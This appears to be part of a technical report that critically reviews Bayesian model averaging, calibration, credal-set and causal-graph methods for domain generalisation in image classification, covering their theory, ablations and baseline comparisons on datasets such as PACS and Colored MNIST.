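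The same method can be applied to accuracy, with a loss of 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each correct one. For the sketch of a dog, the most probable label under the averaged prediction is "dog", with an expected error of 0.39. If the correct parameter setting were known, the expected error would fall to 0.29, because the answer would be "horse" under the first setting and "dog" under the other two. The reducible part is therefore 10 percentage points of expected accuracy, which is not apparent from the 0.16 bits or the variance of 0.049. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must make a prediction anyway. However, the 10 points are an expectation under the model's own beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action under a set of beliefs can still be a poor one if the beliefs don't match reality.

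## What theory predicts about Bayesian averaging on a shifted domain

The argument for averaging over models on a new domain is that the source data are usually consistent with several decision rules. Suppose all the source images are photographs, and two rules identify every giraffe in them, one from its outline and the other from its coat pattern. Given a sketch without a coat pattern, the outline rule might give "giraffe" a probability of 0.95 and the coat rule 0.2. Their equal-weight average is 0.575, which still produces the right label. A single trained network could have learned either rule.

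Part of this advantage holds on every domain. Because the logarithm is concave,

log E_θ p(y|x,θ) ≥ E_θ log p(y|x,θ)

so the averaged prediction has at least as high a log-likelihood as a model drawn at random from the posterior has on average. This is true for sketches as well as photographs. It isn't true for accuracy. If three equally weighted models give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, two of the three are right, but their average is 0.4 and therefore wrong.

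The inequality also compares the average only with a random draw from the posterior. Developers normally use the most probable parameters instead, and these can behave very differently.

### The missing guarantee

The posterior is conditioned only on source images, and Bayes' theorem does not bound the error on a domain with a different distribution. Averaging over the posterior hedges against choosing the wrong prediction rule only while the source data support more than one rule. More source data can concentrate the posterior on a rule that predicts poorly on the new domain.

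In Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of images in the two training domains pooled together, and shape does so for 75%. Suppose these are the only two rules, they have equal prior weight, and each rule's confidence equals its pooled accuracy. The colour rule's natural log-likelihood is then higher by about 0.14 per image, so after 100 images it will typically have about a million times the posterior weight of the shape rule. The Bayesian average is then almost identical to the colour rule, which is wrong on 90% of images in the third domain.

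That failure comes from a change in the label rule. More surprisingly, averaging can also fail under covariate shift, even when a good solution is available.

### Weights that the training data leave free

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts from an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10. The experiment used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive method that draws samples from a close approximation to the true posterior. On clean test images, the average of the sampled networks was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated images, it was 25 points less accurate (44% against 69%).

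The single network uses the maximum a posteriori (MAP) parameters, which are those with the highest posterior probability. With a Gaussian prior, finding them amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

The simplest version of their explanation uses a pixel that is always black in training, such as one in the corner of a handwritten digit. In a fully connected network, neuron j in the first layer computes

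zⱼ = φ(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢⱼ is a weight, bⱼ is a constant and φ is the activation function. If pixel k is zero in every training image, wₖⱼ is always multiplied by zero, so its value has no effect on how well the network fits the labels. Provided that the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior is exactly its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random value there. The MAP solution has the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

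None of this matters until a test image has a bright pixel in that position. Suppose 64 pixels are always black in training, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 then reaches all of them. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the random weights add a term with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √64 = 2.4 to the neuron's input. The MAP solution adds nothing. (The noise level and the prior are ones that Izmailov and colleagues used for handwritten digits, but the number of pixels is invented.)

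In Bayesian linear regression with a zero-centred prior, these random terms cancel out in the average because they are as often negative as positive. The shift leaves the average prediction alone and only widens the spread around it, which is desirable. Neural networks are different because their activation functions aren't linear. The common ReLU function replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the terms no longer cancel. If the rest of the neuron's input is zero, its average output becomes about 0.96, while the MAP solution still outputs zero. Later layers process this change as if it were information about the image.

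The argument extends to any exact linear dependence between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. When a corruption makes the pixels differ, that difference affects the first layer's output. The proof assumes independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases.

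Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position, so a corner that is dark in every training image doesn't leave a weight unconstrained. What matters is which dependences between pixels hold across all the small patches of all the training images. This explains why some corruptions do more harm than others. Moving a digit sideways barely changes its patches, whereas random noise breaks almost every dependence between neighbouring pixels.

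Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits, either along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most or along the 50 in which they vary least. The Bayesian average and the MAP solution were similarly robust to noise along the high-variance directions, but only the MAP solution was robust to noise along the low-variance ones, as the theory predicts.

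### Results on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues used small networks for their main experiments because HMC took hours on eight processors even for these. The table gives percentage accuracy for a fully connected network trained on clean MNIST digits. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a Gaussian in which all the weights are independent.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
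|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

The cruder approximation is at least as accurate as HMC on all four corruptions and more accurate than the MAP solution on two. It treats weights as independent, so it misses most of the harmful spread, which comes from posteriors that fix the sum of two weights and leave their difference free. It would still reproduce the prior for the weights on a pixel that is always black. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution, and Monte Carlo dropout samples parts of one such solution. Good results from these methods under shift are therefore not evidence that the exact Bayesian average would do well.

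The problem also appears when the images come from a different source. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers were nearly 20 points less accurate with HMC than with the MAP solution or a deep ensemble. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another collection of natural images, HMC was more accurate than the MAP solution but much less accurate than the ensemble.

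HMC also did not reliably make up for its lost accuracy with better uncertainty estimates. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its log-likelihood and calibration error were better than the MAP solution's on average, but much worse than the ensemble's under heavy corruption. For impulse noise and pixelation at the highest severity, both measures were also worse than the MAP solution's.

These experiments don't show how much the problem affects the networks used in domain generalisation. Those networks usually start from ImageNet weights, so a weight that the source images don't constrain may stay near its pretrained value. Developers also train them on randomly altered copies of the images. Adding noise or changing colours in this way would probably break many of the linear dependences during training and so constrain the weights that cause the problem. Izmailov and colleagues didn't use such data augmentation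 because it is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian likelihood. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that augmentation makes the posterior underconfident.

The failure is also less likely when only the last layer is Bayesian, as in many uses of the Laplace approximation. With two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, averaging moves the probabilities towards one half but never past it. The predicted label therefore stays the same as the central solution's, and accuracy does not change. With more classes, the label can change, but only if the uncertainty differs between the class scores.

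### Changing the prior

If the posterior keeps the prior's spread in some directions, an obvious remedy is to choose a prior with little spread there. Izmailov and colleagues propose a Gaussian prior for the first layer with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. If the training images don't vary in some direction, the prior variance in that direction is only ε. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

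On noisy MNIST digits, the new prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, it made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, but HMC still did worse than the MAP solution on images with altered contrast.

The first prior helped little with brightness and fog, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, and this can push the whole output below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog but didn't help with Gaussian noise. Izmailov and colleagues designed it after seeing where the first prior failed, which a developer can't do for an unseen domain.

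The covariance prior can also favour the wrong features. In one experiment, ten pixels in each training image encoded the correct digit, but the test images lacked this signal. The new prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and made almost no difference to a convolutional network's. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. The prior helps with directions that never vary in training, but it doesn't address misleading features, which domain generalisation must also handle.

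Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, also start from a feature that is constant in training, but they let the prior depend on the new image x*. With two classes, their prior favours parameters for which

log p(0|x,θ) + log p(1|x,θ)

is large, summed over the training images and x*. Each sum is largest when both probabilities are one half, so including x* favours parameters that are unsure about it. The training labels counteract this effect for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones.

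Their method needs examples of shift during training, so it draws many small random subsets of the source data and penalises differences in performance between them. They prove that, with enough subsets, at least one will probably resemble the target distribution. The main version of the proof assumes that every kind of target image also occurs in the source data, so it does not cover a shift from photographs to sketches.

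The method was more accurate than three earlier methods in all six image tests, which used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and photographs of faces. However, 10% of the training images came from the shifted condition, so the model had seen the target domain during training. The earlier methods all base uncertainty on distance from the training data, and the comparison doesn't show whether the method beats ERM or a deep ensemble.

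It is still unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes predictions more reliable under shift, according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026), which compares nine approximations on sleep recordings. The paper cites Izmailov and colleagues as evidence that a closer approximation to the posterior doesn't necessarily improve robustness.

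### Calibration on every source domain

Like ERM, a posterior computed from pooled source images ignores which domain each image came from. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, show that this information can expose unstable features. They call a classifier f calibrated on multiple domains if, for every source domain e and every probability α that f outputs there,

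E[Y | f(X) = α, domain = e] = α

In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be well calibrated on the pooled data, but it probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

The same check works on Colored MNIST. A rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is calibrated on the pooled training data, but it is right 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both. The colour rule has the higher likelihood on the pooled data, but checking calibration on each domain favours the shape rule.

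Wald and colleagues prove a general version for a simple model. The label is binary and equally frequent in every domain, and the features are Gaussian given the label. Some features have the same distribution in every domain, while d others are spurious, meaning their relation to the label varies between domains. If a linear classifier is calibrated on more than 2d source domains, and those domains differ enough from one another, then it must give every spurious feature zero weight, so it is also calibrated on every other domain of this type. The source domains differ enough in all but exceptional cases.

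The proof uses the fact that each domain adds an equation the classifier's weights must satisfy, because a calibrated classifier's score must predict the label equally strongly in every domain. Non-zero weights on spurious features could satisfy these equations by coincidence in a few domains, but not in more than 2d domains in general position.

This condition is hard to meet in vision. With the target held out, PACS has three source domains, enough for only one spurious feature, while a deep network can have hundreds or thousands of features. The theorem also assumes unlimited data from each domain and doesn't cover networks that learn their own features. Wald and colleagues call their theory a motivation rather than a full justification for the practical method. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a classifier that always outputs the label's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated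 when that frequency is the same in every domain.

One method for deep networks retrains the top layers with a penalty for calibration error on each source domain added to the usual loss. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, this raised an ordinarily trained model's accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. On satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%.

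The hospital result is less certain than it looks, because the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs. Part of the gain may also come from moving the cut-off between the two classes. Rescaling the original model's probabilities on pooled validation data, without retraining, raised accuracy to 71.2%, and with two classes such rescaling changes accuracy mainly by moving the cut-off. It can't remove a spurious feature, because it never reverses the order of two images' probabilities.

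### A set of possible domains instead of a distribution

A Bayesian could try to close the gap by treating the future domain as another unknown and giving it a probability distribution. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, reject this approach. Let Π be a distribution over possible domains P. The expected loss of a model f is then

E_{P∼Π} E_P[ℓ(f(X),Y)] = E_{P̄}[ℓ(f(X),Y)]

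where P̄ is the average of all the domains under Π. Choosing f by expected loss is therefore the same as assuming that future images come from one known domain, P̄. Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the statistician Peter Walley and conclude that a distribution over domains brings back the assumption that domain generalisation was meant to avoid. The equation applies only to expected loss, however. Someone who wanted to limit the loss on, say, 95% of future domains could still use Π without reducing it to a single domain.

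Singh and colleagues instead use a credal set, which is a set of distributions with no probabilities assigned to its members. One model is better than another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution in the set. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, so the developer can't choose a single best one.

They leave the choice to the operator, such as a doctor who uses the model. The network receives a number λ between 0 and 1 along with each image, which sets how cautious the prediction should be. Training aims to minimise the average loss over all source domains at λ = 0 and the loss on the worst domain at λ = 1. In between, it focuses on the worst domains, and on a smaller share of them as λ rises. If a model's error rates on four domains are 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, the quantity to minimise is 15% at λ = 0, 22.5% at λ = 0.5 and 30% at λ = 1. Each training update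 is meant to improve the model for some values of λ without making it worse for any other.

Singh and colleagues also prove that the extra loss at the operator's chosen λ shrinks with more images per domain and more sampled λ values. The proof assumes a bounded loss, a model that exactly minimises the training objective, and a linear rule for combining the domains' losses. Their own rule is linear only at λ = 0, because which domains are worst depends on the model. More importantly, the credal set contains only mixtures of the source domains. No mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains a sketch, so the bound doesn't cover the sketch domain.

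Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, bike rentals and a version of Colored MNIST with ten training domains. On three test domains of coloured digits, it scored 95.8%, 69.5% and 70.3%, while ERM scored 96.1%, 59.2% and 28.3%. The method's first score came from a low λ and the other two from a high one, so an operator would need to know which kind of domain to expect to match all three. The researchers acknowledge that operators may struggle to say how cautious they want to be. None of the tests used photographs or a large pretrained network.

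## Experiments with Bayesian weights and causal graphs

Theory doesn't guarantee that averaging over models will raise accuracy on an unseen domain, so the case for it depends on experiments. In *A Bit More Bayesian*, Xiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) described Bayesian neural networks as unexplored in domain generalisation. They made only the last two layers of a network Bayesian, where this required the least computation.

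### Bayesian layers that agree across domains

Xiao and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, as the backbone that turns images into features. They used variational inference to learn the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for each weight in the last feature layer (φ) and the classifier (ψ). All earlier weights remained single numbers.

They also wanted the network to treat images of the same class alike in every domain. Take an image x_t from one source domain and an image x_s of the same class from another, with features z_t and z_s. Averaged over such pairs and over sampled weights, the loss is

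−log p(y_t|x_t,ψ,φ) + λ_ψ KL[p(y_t|z_t,ψ) ‖ p(y_s|z_s,ψ)] + λ_φ KL[p(z_t|x_t,φ) ‖ p(z_s|x_s,φ)] + KL[q(ψ) ‖ p(ψ)] + KL[q(φ) ‖ p(φ)]

The first term is the usual classification loss. The two terms with λ penalise differences between domains in the predictions and the features, and the last two terms keep the weight distributions q close to their priors p.

Each training step picks one source domain to stand in for the target and draws a batch of images from it. For each of these images, it also draws images of the same class from the other source domains (up to sixteen per class and domain on PACS). It then samples ten sets of weights for each Bayesian layer and updates the network to reduce the loss. Training runs for 10,000 steps.

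Gaussian weights make the features Gaussian too, so the agreement terms compare distributions instead of single points. If two features have means a and b and the same standard deviation δ, the divergence between them is (a − b)²/(2δ²). A difference of 1 between the means gives a divergence of 0.5 when δ is 1 but 50 when δ is 0.1. The weight uncertainty thus controls how strictly features must agree, so the two parts of the method aren't fully separate.

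The agreement terms also don't quite match the definition they are based on. Xiao and colleagues define a model as invariant if its output stays the same when an image moves to another domain, for example when a photograph of a giraffe becomes a painting of the same giraffe. PACS has no such pairs, so the agreement terms compare different images of the same class. If one image is blurred and the other clear, the loss pushes their class probabilities together, even though their aleatoric uncertainty differs.

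### What weight uncertainty adds

The ablations on PACS test each component separately. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out domain. The same network without either component scored 80.28 ± 0.42%.

| Layers changed | Bayesian weights only | Agreement term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 81.93 ± 0.22 | 82.46 ± 0.67 | 84.11 ± 0.39 |
| Last feature layer | 82.02 ± 0.26 | 82.94 ± 0.53 | 83.71 ± 0.65 |
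| Both layers | 83.54 ± 0.34 | 83.39 ± 0.52 | 85.45 ± 0.24 |

With both layers changed, Bayesian weights alone added 3.26 points and the agreement term alone added 3.11. Adding Bayesian weights to the agreement term gained 2.06 points more. The full method's gain of 5.17 points is less than the sum of the separate gains, 6.37, so their effects partly overlap, although Xiao and colleagues describe the combination as a synergy. When only the classifier changes, the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains.

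The 2.06-point difference is not due to weight uncertainty alone, because the agreement term also changes from comparing single values in the ordinary network to comparing distributions in the Bayesian one.

The ablations also don't show how Bayesian weights help. Sampling weights during training adds noise, which can regularise a network much as dropout does and may lead to different, better mean weights. Averaging the sampled predictions at test time could also help. Testing the trained network with its mean weights would separate the two effects, but Xiao and colleagues don't report such a test. For the version with only a Bayesian classifier, training noise is the likelier explanation because, as noted earlier, averaging over a Gaussian last layer can do little to change the predicted label.

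The prior mattered about as much as the weight uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. Replacing it with a standard Gaussian lowered accuracy on all four domains, including a drop from 83.92% to 81.95% on art paintings. Adding a third Bayesian layer barely changed average accuracy (85.51%), and adding the agreement term to that layer reduced the average to 84.96%. With twenty weight samples per layer, three Bayesian layers exceeded the memory of a 32-gigabyte processor.

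The method also beat its baseline on the other datasets. On Office-Home it scored 66.42%, compared with the baseline's 62.55%. In a test on rotated images of clothing, the source domains were rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and the target domains by 0 and 90 degrees. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 83.5% at the target angles, but only from 89.6% to 91.5% at the source angles.

In this report's terms, the method represents epistemic uncertainty in two layers but never calculates a score for it. It has no separate aleatoric estimate, and it uses the domain only to pair images during training. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy but neither calibration error nor log-likelihood, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the weight uncertainty was larger for sketches than for photographs. They show misclassified images for which the true label came second with a high probability, and credit this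 to the uncertainty in the model, but they don't show what the ordinary network predicted for the same images.

### Averaging the posteriors of separate domains

Shen and colleagues argue that such methods use Bayesian networks to align features but neglect the posterior. Their method, Posterior Generalization (PTG), learns a posterior on each source domain and combines these posteriors.

Their theorem assumes that the information in a domain consists of two independent parts, Dᶜ, which is the same in every domain, and Dᵛ, which varies. If a model's parameters are ω, then

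p(ω|Dᶜ) = E[p(ω|Dᶜ,Dᵛ)]

where the average is over the possible values of Dᵛ. The proof takes a few lines. By the ordinary rules of probability, the left side is always an average of p(ω|Dᶜ,Dᵛ) weighted by p(Dᵛ|Dᶜ), and independence makes those weights equal to p(Dᵛ).

In practice, the method treats each source domain as one random draw of Dᵛ. The posterior from domain i then represents p(ω|Dᶜ,Dᵛᵢ), and the average of the N source posteriors approximates the invariant posterior. This does not require identifying Dᶜ or extracting it from the images.

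Shen and colleagues replace this average with a single Gaussian for each weight. If domain i gives the weight a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ, the combined Gaussian has

mean = average of mᵢ, and variance = average of vᵢ + variance of the mᵢ

For example, if three domains give a weight means of −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined mean is 0 and the combined standard deviation is 0.82. A posterior computed from the pooled data would multiply the evidence from the three domains instead of averaging their posteriors. With Gaussian likelihoods and a flat prior, its mean would also be 0, but its standard deviation would be only 0.06. PTG therefore preserves the disagreement between domains, which pooling hides, as uncertainty about the weight. The single Gaussian is still a crude summary, because in this example it peaks at 0, a value that has almost no probability under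 two of the three domain posteriors.

The between-domain variance is a form of domain uncertainty, although Shen and colleagues don't use that name. It describes a weight, not an image or a target domain, so it can't show which test images are unfamiliar.

They defend the independence assumption by arguing that domain-invariant learning would have no solution if shared and specific information could never be separated. This explains why the method needs the assumption but does not show that real domains satisfy it. Three source domains, the minimum that Shen and colleagues recommend, are also a very small sample of the possible values of Dᵛ.

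Averaging also can't remove a misleading feature that all the source domains share. In Colored MNIST, for example, the relation between colour and label has the same direction in both training domains and reverses only in the third, so both posteriors and their average would favour the colour rule.

Separately trained networks are also hard to combine, because the same position in two networks can have different functions. A filter that responds to edges in one network may respond to background colour in the other, so averaging them would be meaningless. PTG therefore starts every domain's network from the same trained model and uses a small learning rate to keep the copies close together. At each step, it updates each copy on its own domain's images, combines the copies with the formulas above, and then updates the combined network on images from all the domains. The copies share one non-Bayesian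 classifier. This stage takes only about 50 steps.

A lighter version, PTG-Lite, uses ordinary networks and has no distribution over weights after training. It averages each weight over the domains and sets the weight to zero if its standard deviation is more than 5% or 10% of its mean.

### Results with and without a posterior

Shen and colleagues tested both versions in DomainBed with ResNet-18. For each method, they drew five random sets of hyperparameters, ran each set with five random starts, and reported results for the set with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. The table gives percentage accuracy and the standard deviation over the five starts.

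| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.8 ± 1.2 | 75.7 ± 0.2 | 58.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.5 | 64.0 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 0.7 | 40.9 ± 0.6 | 63.9 |
| PTG-Lite | 83.0 ± 0.3 | 75.9 ± 0.3 | 60.9 ± 0.0 | 44.9 ± 0.4 | 66.2 |
| PTG | 83.7 ± 0.1 | 76.1 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.4 | 44.7 ± 1.2 | 66.5 |

Replacing the ordinary network with a Bayesian one helped on PACS, hurt on VLCS and made almost no difference on average. Shen and colleagues conclude that applying Bayesian networks directly brings little benefit. This qualifies the earlier result from Xiao and colleagues, whose ablations used only PACS. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Shen and colleagues put the Bayesian layers in the feature network and use an ordinary classifier.

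Even on PACS, Bayesian weights helped most on different domains in the two studies. Xiao and colleagues reported their largest accuracy gain, 7.0 points, on art paintings, and a gain of 3.3 points on sketches. Shen and colleagues reported gains of 7.2 points on sketches and 0.2 on art paintings, with slight losses on cartoons and photographs. If weight uncertainty helped consistently, the two sets of results would probably be more similar.

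PTG improved on ERM by 2.5 points on average, but PTG-Lite achieved 2.2 of those points without a posterior. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining networks tuned to separate domains, not from representing uncertainty about weights. With ResNet-50, a deeper backbone, PTG-Lite scored 71.5%, PTG 71.0%, the plain Bayesian network 69.0% and ERM 68.9%.

Shen and colleagues attribute PTG's lower score with ResNet-50 to a change they made to save memory. They computed the loss for each sampled network and averaged the losses, whereas with ResNet-18 they averaged the networks' predictions before computing the loss. Their stated variational objective averages the losses. If the change explains the lower score, PTG's small lead with ResNet-18 depends on departing from that objective.

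PTG also raised the average accuracy of three other domain generalisation methods by 2.2 to 2.9 points when it started from their trained networks, so the gain is unlikely to depend on one particular starting model. But PTG always adds training at a reduced learning rate, and the comparisons don't include a network that was trained for the same extra steps without combining or dropping weights. On TerraIncognita, most of the gain over ERM came from one camera location, where accuracy rose from 32.1% to 40.7%, while accuracy at another location fell slightly.

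### Sampling causal graphs

Putting a distribution over a network's weights still treats its structure as correct. *CGU-Bayes*, a paper at the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), puts the distribution over causal graphs instead. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the variables in this case are the image, the label, the domain and a set of hidden features. If the graph is right, it identifies features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Limited or biased data can produce the wrong graph, so the method samples several.

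The supplement to *CGU-Bayes* describes first training an encoder to turn each image into hidden features Z, using the training images, labels and domains. Z has 32 features for Colored MNIST and 50 for the other datasets. DAG-GFlowNet then builds causal graphs edge by edge, sampling each graph with approximately its posterior probability. For each of ten sampled graphs, the method selects the label's Markov blanket, which is the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these features are known, the rest of the graph adds no information about the label. A small classifier for each graph learns to predict the label from only the selected features.

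The method discards sampled graphs that violate its assumptions. One assumption is that the domain has no direct link to the label and isn't in the label's Markov blanket. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because its colour depends on both the label and the domain. The domain is therefore another cause of one of the label's effects, which puts it in the blanket.

The hidden features also need stable meanings, or the graphs would connect different quantities each time. The supplement cites a theorem that, given infinite data, the encoder recovers the true features, up to reordering and rescaling-like transformations of each one. One condition is that the training data must have more distinct combinations of label and domain than there are statistics describing the features, which number at least two per feature. With 32 features, this requires at least 65 combinations, but the Colored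 MNIST training data have four. With 50 features, it requires at least 101, but PACS has 21 and VLCS has 15. Of the classification datasets used, only Office-Home has enough, with 195. On Colored MNIST, the developers found that encoders trained from different random starts learned strongly correlated features, so the method may work without the theorem's guarantee.

### Weighting the graphs by entropy

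For a test image x, the exact average over graphs would weight each graph G by p(x|G), the probability of the image under that graph. This would favour graphs that suit the image's domain. It can't be computed because the label and the domain's properties are unknown, so *CGU-Bayes* substitutes a quantity based on the entropy split:

U(x|G) = H[average of p(y|z)] − average of H[p(y|z)]

The encoder draws several samples z of the selected features for each image, and both averages are over these samples. Each graph's weight is proportional to exp(−αU), where α is a positive number, usually 1. The final prediction is the weighted average of the graphs' predictions.

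Suppose that for two samples of the features, the classifier for graph A gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the classifier for graph B gives 0.9 and 0.1. In natural-log units, U is 0.01 for A and 0.37 for B, so with α = 1 their weights are 0.59 and 0.41. A third classifier that always output 0.5 would have a U of zero and would receive more weight than either. A classifier that relied on a clear but misleading colour would also have a U close to zero. A low U means that the features' spread has little effect on the prediction, and this can happen even when the graph doesn't suit the new domain.

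The weights nevertheless had a large effect in the Colored MNIST ablation, where removing them lowered accuracy on the unseen domain from 70.5% to 55.8%. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most about 75%. With two classes, U can't exceed the natural log of 2, so at α = 1 no graph can have more than twice the weight of another. Weights this similar can change a label only if the unweighted average lies between one third and two thirds. If the developers used α = 1 here and the ablation simply made the weights equal, the unweighted average must have been in that range for at least 14.7% of the test images.

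*CGU-Bayes* calls U epistemic uncertainty, but U doesn't fit this report's definition of the term. U measures the effect of uncertainty about an image's features on the prediction of a fixed model. A blurred photograph from a familiar domain could produce a high U, and more training data wouldn't restore the detail lost to the blur. U therefore mixes aleatoric uncertainty with the encoder's uncertainty about the new domain.

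A second formula measures the disagreement between graphs. It subtracts the weighted average of the graphs' entropies from the entropy of the final prediction, which gives the epistemic uncertainty about the graph for each image. The weighted average itself is labelled aleatoric. However, each graph's entropy already includes U, so the same uncertainty about features counts as epistemic in the first formula and aleatoric in the second.

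Another score describes a whole training set instead of an image. It is the average distance between lists of the features in each graph's Markov blanket. A high score means that the data are consistent with many different choices of features. None of these quantities measures domain uncertainty directly, although the weights use U as a substitute for how well a graph fits the target domain.

### Results of the causal method

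The experiments on standard datasets used ResNet-50 and averaged results over five random starts. CMBRL, an earlier method, selects a single set of causal features. According to an online summary of *CGU-Bayes*, the ++ version also includes models trained by other leading methods and applies the same kind of weighting to them.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.2 | 83.5 | 66.5 |
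| CMBRL | 82.3 | 89.1 | 67.0 |
| CGU-Bayes | 82.5 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| CGU-Bayes++ | 82.9 | 90.5 | 69.5 |

CGU-Bayes scores 3.0 to 5.5 points higher than ERM, but about the same as CMBRL on VLCS and PACS. On those two datasets, causal feature selection could explain the whole gain, without any contribution from the posterior over graphs. The Office-Home result is more favourable, with CGU-Bayes 2.5 points ahead of CMBRL and little variation between runs.

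The method's developers expected this pattern. According to the summary, plentiful data make the sampled graphs similar, so their average reduces to a single model. The benefit should appear when data are scarce or noisy, and the developers built a dataset to test this. A machine stretched part of a pig's heart valve in two directions, and the model had to predict the two stresses from a photograph. The seven ratios between the stresses served as domains. The summary gives an average relative squared error of 54.2% for CGU-Bayes, 59.7% with equal weights and 62.9% for CMBRL. All 26,526 images show the same specimen, so the experiment tests generalisation to new stress ratios but not to new valves.

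The choice of graph sampler mattered far more than any of these differences. On Colored MNIST with 32 features, DAG-GFlowNet gave 74.1% accuracy on the unseen domain. Four other samplers gave 69.5%, 60.8%, 58.5% and 21.7%, although all five are designed to approximate a posterior over causal graphs from the same data. The 74.1% is therefore evidence for DAG-GFlowNet's approximation, not for Bayesian averaging over graphs in general.

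There is little outside evidence on how far such posteriors can be trusted. In *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026) write that it is poorly understood how these methods behave when a hidden common cause affects several variables. They study simple linear models, but photographs have many possible hidden causes, such as lighting and the photographer's preferences.

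### Limits of developers' own comparisons

An ablation by a method's developers is good evidence that a component helped in one setup, because the code, backbone and data stay the same. Xiao and colleagues gained 3.26 points by making both layers Bayesian. The spread was about 0.4 points, so luck in the random starts is unlikely to explain the gain.

Claims to beat earlier methods are much weaker. On PACS, Xiao and colleagues' average of 85.45%, with a spread of 0.24, was 0.30 points above the best earlier result in their table. They don't state the number of runs or give a spread for the earlier method. If both methods had the same spread, the lead would be about two standard errors with five runs each, or about one and a half with three. The spread also reflects only the randomness of training. Repeating training with other seeds doesn't add target domains, and PACS has only four.

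Baselines can also differ in ways that favour the new method. *CGU-Bayes* reports its own results with ResNet-50 but compares them with PTG figures that Shen and colleagues obtained with ResNet-18. This makes CGU-Bayes look 7.9 points better than PTG on Office-Home, but the lead falls to 0.1 points against Shen and colleagues' ResNet-50 result of 69.4%. The Office-Home figures for *A Bit More Bayesian* have the same problem. They match that paper's ResNet-18 results for all four domains, including the spreads, although the CGU-Bayes supplement lists the method among those its developers reran.

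Even the reported accuracy of ERM varies between papers. With ResNet-50 on PACS, it is 83.5% in *CGU-Bayes*, 85.5% in Shen and colleagues' table and 85.7% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's. CGU-Bayes would gain about 3.5 points over ERM, instead of 5.5, if it were compared with either of the higher figures.

Shen and colleagues gave every method the same number of random settings in their main experiment, which makes it the fairest comparison of the three. But when they chose settings by holding out a source domain, PTG's lead over the best competitor shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. In that experiment ERM scored 65.5% on Office-Home, compared with 58.9% in the main table, even though the backbone is listed as ResNet-18 in both tables. The higher score is close to their ResNet-50 result of 66.5%, so the two experiments may have used different backbones.

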